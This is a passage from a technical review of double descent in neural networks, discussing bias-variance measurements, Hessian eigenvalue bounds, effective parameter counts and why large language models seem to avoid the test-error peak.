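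The hypothesis has not held up especially well as a general law. Nakkiran and colleagues admitted that they had no principled way to choose ε and no formal definition of "well below" or "well above", so the hypothesis is hard to refute. A second descent over training time can also occur far from any threshold, as in Heckel and Yilmaz's model with two coefficients. Nakkiran and colleagues' measurements are still the standard demonstration that deep networks can have a peak in test error.

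### Regularisation and early stopping

In the linear models, a ridge penalty tuned separately for each width removes the peak, while a small fixed penalty only flattens it. The deep learning experiments mostly test fixed penalties. In one experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues trained convolutional networks with weight decay and 20% label noise, and still found double descent over both width and epochs. They did not retune the penalty at each width, so the result doesn't contradict the theory, but it shows that adding weight decay does not always remove the peak.

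When Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each run at its best point, most of the peaks disappeared, and more data did not hurt in any setting. The one exception was ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, which still had a peak over width. This differs from the solvable model with a frozen first layer, where Bodin and Macris found that early stopping prevents the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues did not settle why the peak remained in ResNet18.

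### Bias and variance in a trained ResNet

A test error curve cannot show whether bias or variance causes a peak, so Yang and colleagues measured both in ResNet34, a 34-layer relative of ResNet18. They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in half and trained one network on each half. Half the squared distance between the two networks' predictions is an unbiased estimate of the variance, and subtracting it from the risk gives the bias. They repeated this for three random splits, training six networks at each width. The base width, the number of filters in the first block, ranged from 2 to 64, with 16 as the standard value.

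Bias fell steadily with width. Variance rose and then fell, but it was small compared with the bias, so the total risk fell at every step, with no double descent. The estimates seem reliable because separate estimates from two parts of the data differed by about 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance.

Label noise produced double descent in the risk. With 10,000 images per network and 10% or 20% of the labels randomised, the variance grew enough to outweigh the falling bias over part of the range. All of these runs used weight decay.

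The same pattern of bias and variance appeared in two other deep architectures, on CIFAR-100, and in networks with one hidden layer trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, required a generalised definition of bias and variance. The variance again had a single peak, but this time it dominated the risk, which also rose before it fell. Whether a classifier's risk peaks can therefore depend on the loss function as well as on the network and the data.

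Neal had earlier found that variance falls with width in large networks. Neal also re-examined the 1992 experiments of Geman and colleagues and concluded that there had never been strong evidence for a bias-variance trade-off as the number of parameters grows. Yang and colleagues remark that the hump in variance is already visible in Neal's plots, though Neal did not point it out.

### Does the frozen layer explain the hump?

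Yang and colleagues present their theorem on the two-layer linear network as support for these measurements. In the theorem, data are unlimited and all the variance comes from the frozen random first layer, which keeps some input directions and loses others. ResNet34 has no frozen layer, and training can align its filters with the signal, so its variance does not necessarily have the same cause.

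Their own experiments suggest that the starting weights explain at most part of the variance in the deep networks. The variance rose with fewer training images and with label noise. Neither effect could occur in the theorem's limit, where every training sample leads to the same predictor once the first layer is fixed. Some of the variance in the deep networks must therefore come from the training data, alone or in combination with the starting weights. Their estimator cannot measure how much, because the two networks it compares differ in their training data.

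Neal tried to separate the sources of variance. Variance due to initialisation was substantial in networks too small to fit the data, and it fell steadily with width in larger ones. In the larger networks, total variance was much lower and came mainly from the sampling of the data. The theorem may therefore describe a real effect in narrow networks, but it leaves out sampling, the main source of variance in wide ones. The split between the two sources is itself uncertain because, as Adlam and Pennington pointed out, Neal's method attributes to initialisation all the variance it shares with sampling.

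The linear theory also predicts another hump in variance, which appears under the best ridge penalty without any peak in risk. This looks closer to ResNet34 trained with weight decay on clean labels, but the relative sizes of bias and variance don't match. In the linear model, variance exceeds bias once the risk drops below half that of a constant guess. ResNet34 classifies most CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it should be well past that point, yet its bias stayed larger than its variance.

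The networks with one hidden layer would allow a cleaner test. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the theorem puts the greatest variance near 392 hidden units, whatever the number of samples. If the hump instead comes from barely fitting the data, it should move to larger widths as the dataset grows. Yang and colleagues call the hump the main mystery, and their theorem leaves it largely unexplained.

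### Small eigenvalues at finite width

Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, object that nearly all the theory of double descent concerns linear or kernel regression and ignores the choice of loss function. Their analysis applies to any finite network trained to a minimum of its loss.

They consider what happens when one new example joins the training set. Let ∇ℓ be the gradient of the loss on that example and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. To first order, the weights move by −H⁻¹∇ℓ/(n + 1), which lowers the loss on the new example by ∇ℓᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ/(n + 1). Averaging over new examples gives

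test loss ≈ loss on a new example once it is in the training set + tr(H⁻¹C)/(n + 1),

where C is the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ. Near the threshold the first term is close to zero, because the network can fit the added example. The second term is large if H has a tiny eigenvalue in a direction where new examples have sizeable gradients. From this, Singh and colleagues derive a lower bound on the test loss that is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of H. For squared error, one output and some assumptions about the gradients at initialisation, that eigenvalue vanishes at a fixed ratio of parameters to samples, and the bound diverges.

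In ReLU networks with two or three layers, trained on a small, deliberately hard version of the handwritten-digit task, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue dropped towards zero at the widths where the test loss peaked. The networks had to be small because computing all the eigenvalues takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters.

The obvious reply is that this is the linear explanation again. For squared error at a perfect fit, the nonzero eigenvalues of H are those of a kernel matrix built from the network's own gradients, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. In a two-layer linear network with one output and both layers trained, that matrix is

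X(‖a‖²I + WᵀW)Xᵀ/n,

with the same bracket as in the training equation. Its smallest nonzero eigenvalue collapses at n = d for any width. If only the second layer trains, the bracket reduces to WᵀW and, for h < d, the collapse moves to n = h. Both are where the solvable models put their peaks.

The linear case also shows that a small eigenvalue is not sufficient for a peak, since a frozen square first layer with h = d < n gives H tiny eigenvalues but produces no peak. The full trace term accounts for this because C is also small in those directions. The bound explains the peak, but no lower bound can establish the second descent, because the test loss can stay high even when the bound falls again past the threshold.

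The paper does go beyond the linear models in its treatment of the loss function. With K output classes, the peak lies where the number of parameters is about Kn for squared error and near n for cross-entropy. Near the cross-entropy peak, the network's predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the whole Hessian vanishes, including its largest eigenvalues. The training loss there reached zero to machine precision within 40,000 epochs, while in larger networks past the threshold it was still above 0.00001 after 80,000.

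### Width when the features are trained

Ba and colleagues proved that, for a linear target and certain smooth activation functions, risk doesn't depend on width when training starts from very small weights. Risk depends strongly on width in the image experiments, but those experiments don't meet the conditions of the proof. Image labels are not a linear function of the pixels, and Nakkiran and colleagues, for example, used their software's default starting weights.

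Ba and colleagues also suspected that a trained network could have a peak near h = n/d. Their proof does not rule this out because it does not cover widths that small. Counting parameters for one output, as Singh and colleagues do, puts the peak in the same place.

One well-known example of double descent may be an artefact of the starting weights. When Belkin's group trained two-layer networks on handwritten digits, they started each small network from the trained weights of the next smaller one, but started the networks past the threshold from random weights. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, repeated the experiment and found that the second descent began exactly at the switch to random weights. On CIFAR-10 they started every network from random weights, and test error still showed a double descent as the number of hidden units grew. A proper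 test of the linear prediction would keep the data fixed and shrink the starting weights step by step to see whether the curve flattens.

### Does counting parameters create the peak?

A different criticism concerns the horizontal axis. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that the early demonstrations outside deep learning joined two curves end to end. Belkin's group grew a decision tree to its maximum size, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. The error falls when only the number of trees increases, and either falls or follows a U shape when only their size does. The peak appears where the experimenter switches from increasing size to increasing number, and switching earlier moves or removes it.

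Curth and colleagues find that linear regression can also grow in two ways. Past the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to ordinary least squares on n directions extracted from all the features. Adding features improves those directions but does not increase their number. The researchers varied the number of directions and the number of extra features separately on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and could place the peak at 2,500 directions or create several peaks in a single curve.

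They then replace the raw parameter count with an effective one. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. If s(x) is the vector of weights for an input x, the effective number of parameters is n times the average of ‖s(x)‖² over a chosen set of inputs. For ordinary least squares, this equals the number of coefficients when the average is over the training inputs. When the average is over test inputs, the effective number decreases beyond the interpolation threshold, and plotting error against it gives U-shaped curves instead of double descent.

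Curth and colleagues left deep networks as an open question. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) addressed it in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* by replacing each small step of training with its linear approximation and adding up the steps. With squared error, the trained network's prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term from the starting weights. They applied this method to networks with one hidden layer trained to tell cats from dogs. As width grew, the effective number of parameters kept rising on the training images but fell on test images once the network was past the interpolation threshold.

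The strongest reply to this programme comes from Allerbo and Schön, who object that the effective count is implicitly defined through the error on new data, so by construction it cannot show a double descent. The linear models illustrate this. For isotropic inputs, the average of ‖s(x)‖² over new inputs equals the variance due to label noise divided by σ². The effective number of parameters is n times that ratio, so it peaks wherever the noise variance does.

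The objection goes slightly too far, because the effective parameter count leaves out the bias. In the running example, with a frozen first layer and d/n = 2, a network with n/2 hidden units and an infinitely wide one both have n effective parameters, but their risks are 1.56 and 0.56. Plotting risk against the effective count therefore does not turn double descent into a single U in this model, because the same count can correspond to two different risks. Curth and colleagues are right that raw parameters play different roles before and after the threshold, but the frozen-layer network is fitted by the same method at every width, and its risk still peaks at h = n.

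Allerbo and Schön measure complexity without using the error. They take the gradients of the network's output with respect to its trainable weights at two random inputs, and define complexity as 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between them. If the gradients at different inputs point in similar directions, the model has little freedom to treat the inputs differently. For networks whose features change, they average the measure over training and give more weight to steps that reduced the loss more.

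With random Fourier features and random forests, complexity rose with model size, and double descent remained when error was plotted against complexity. With trained networks and boosted trees, complexity eventually fell as the models grew, and the same plot showed no double descent. For isotropic inputs, the two-layer linear network shows a milder version of this contrast. With a frozen first layer, the complexity measure is about 1 − 1/h − 1/d, which rises with the width h. If only the first layer is trained, the measure is 1 − 1/d at every width. With d = 100, widening the network from 10 to 1,000 units raises the measure from 0.89 to 0.989 if the first layer is frozen, but leaves it at 0.99 if only the first layer is trained.

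This is the clearest sign so far that frozen and trained features differ in practice in the way the linear theory suggests, but it rests on a few small experiments and one way of averaging over training. Changing the complexity measure also changes only the horizontal axis of the plot, so doubling the number of hidden units near the threshold produces the same rise in test error whichever measure is used.

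### Language models and one pass over the data

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* reports that double descent generally does not appear in the main 2020 and 2022 scaling studies of language models, or in a 2022 study of vision transformers. It describes double descent as a curiosity that rarely causes problems for people who build large models, and suggests that early stopping and the regularising effect of SGD may help to hide it.

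For language models there is a simpler reason. When a model makes about one pass over its data, each batch is new to it, so its loss on the batch before the update estimates its test loss. Such a model cannot reach a training error near zero unless it memorises text after a single exposure or can already predict new text almost perfectly. By the definition of effective model complexity, it is far from fitting its training set, in the regime where a larger model should help. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's solvable deep linear networks, test error likewise fell steadily as width grew when every step used fresh samples.

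Parameter counts also suggest that language models train far from the double descent peak. If a model has a billion parameters and trains once on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the same ratio in least squares would put the variance at about 5% of the noise variance. The comparison is loose because a language model is neither linear nor trained to convergence.

A peak can occur with language data. Nakkiran and colleagues' translation models had one, but they were trained for 80,000 steps on as few as 4,000 sentences, so each sentence was repeated many times. If developers ran short of text and repeated what they had, the linear account predicts that large models would move towards the threshold. The scaling studies are only indirect evidence of how far from the threshold these models are now, because a smooth curve of test loss doesn't show how close a model is to fitting its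 training data.

### Telling the explanations apart

Other explanations appeal to compression. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) measures effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. Among networks with almost no training error, lower effective dimensionality correlated with better test performance. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, and notes that, past the peak, larger models can fit the data about equally well while being more compressible.

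Curth and colleagues object that a dimensionality computed from the Hessian cannot explain the peak in linear regression, because this dimensionality does not fall past the threshold. Adding features to a regression cannot shrink the n largest singular values of the data matrix, so once d exceeds n, the number of well-determined directions can only grow towards n. Rescaling the features could change this, but the result would then depend on the scaling.

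Most of the existing evidence fits several explanations. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging several networks helps most near the threshold, and *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* cites work in which Bayesian averaging over many well-fitting networks removes the peak altogether. The linear theory predicts both results, but so would any account in which networks at the threshold are unstable. The collapsing eigenvalue that Singh and colleagues measured, though only in small networks, comes closer to a test of the mechanism, since the theory predicts which quantity should become small and where.

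A sharper test would be to train networks on every combination of several datasets and several sets of starting weights, at widths on both sides of the peak. One could then divide the variance into the same components that Lin and Dobriban calculated. For a frozen first layer, they found that the terms combining data with initialisation diverge at the threshold, while the variance from each source alone stays finite. If both layers learn and the network has one output, the linear theory instead predicts that the whole divergence comes from the average predictor and that the variance across starting weights vanishes. Explanations based on complexity or compression do not predict how the variance divides.
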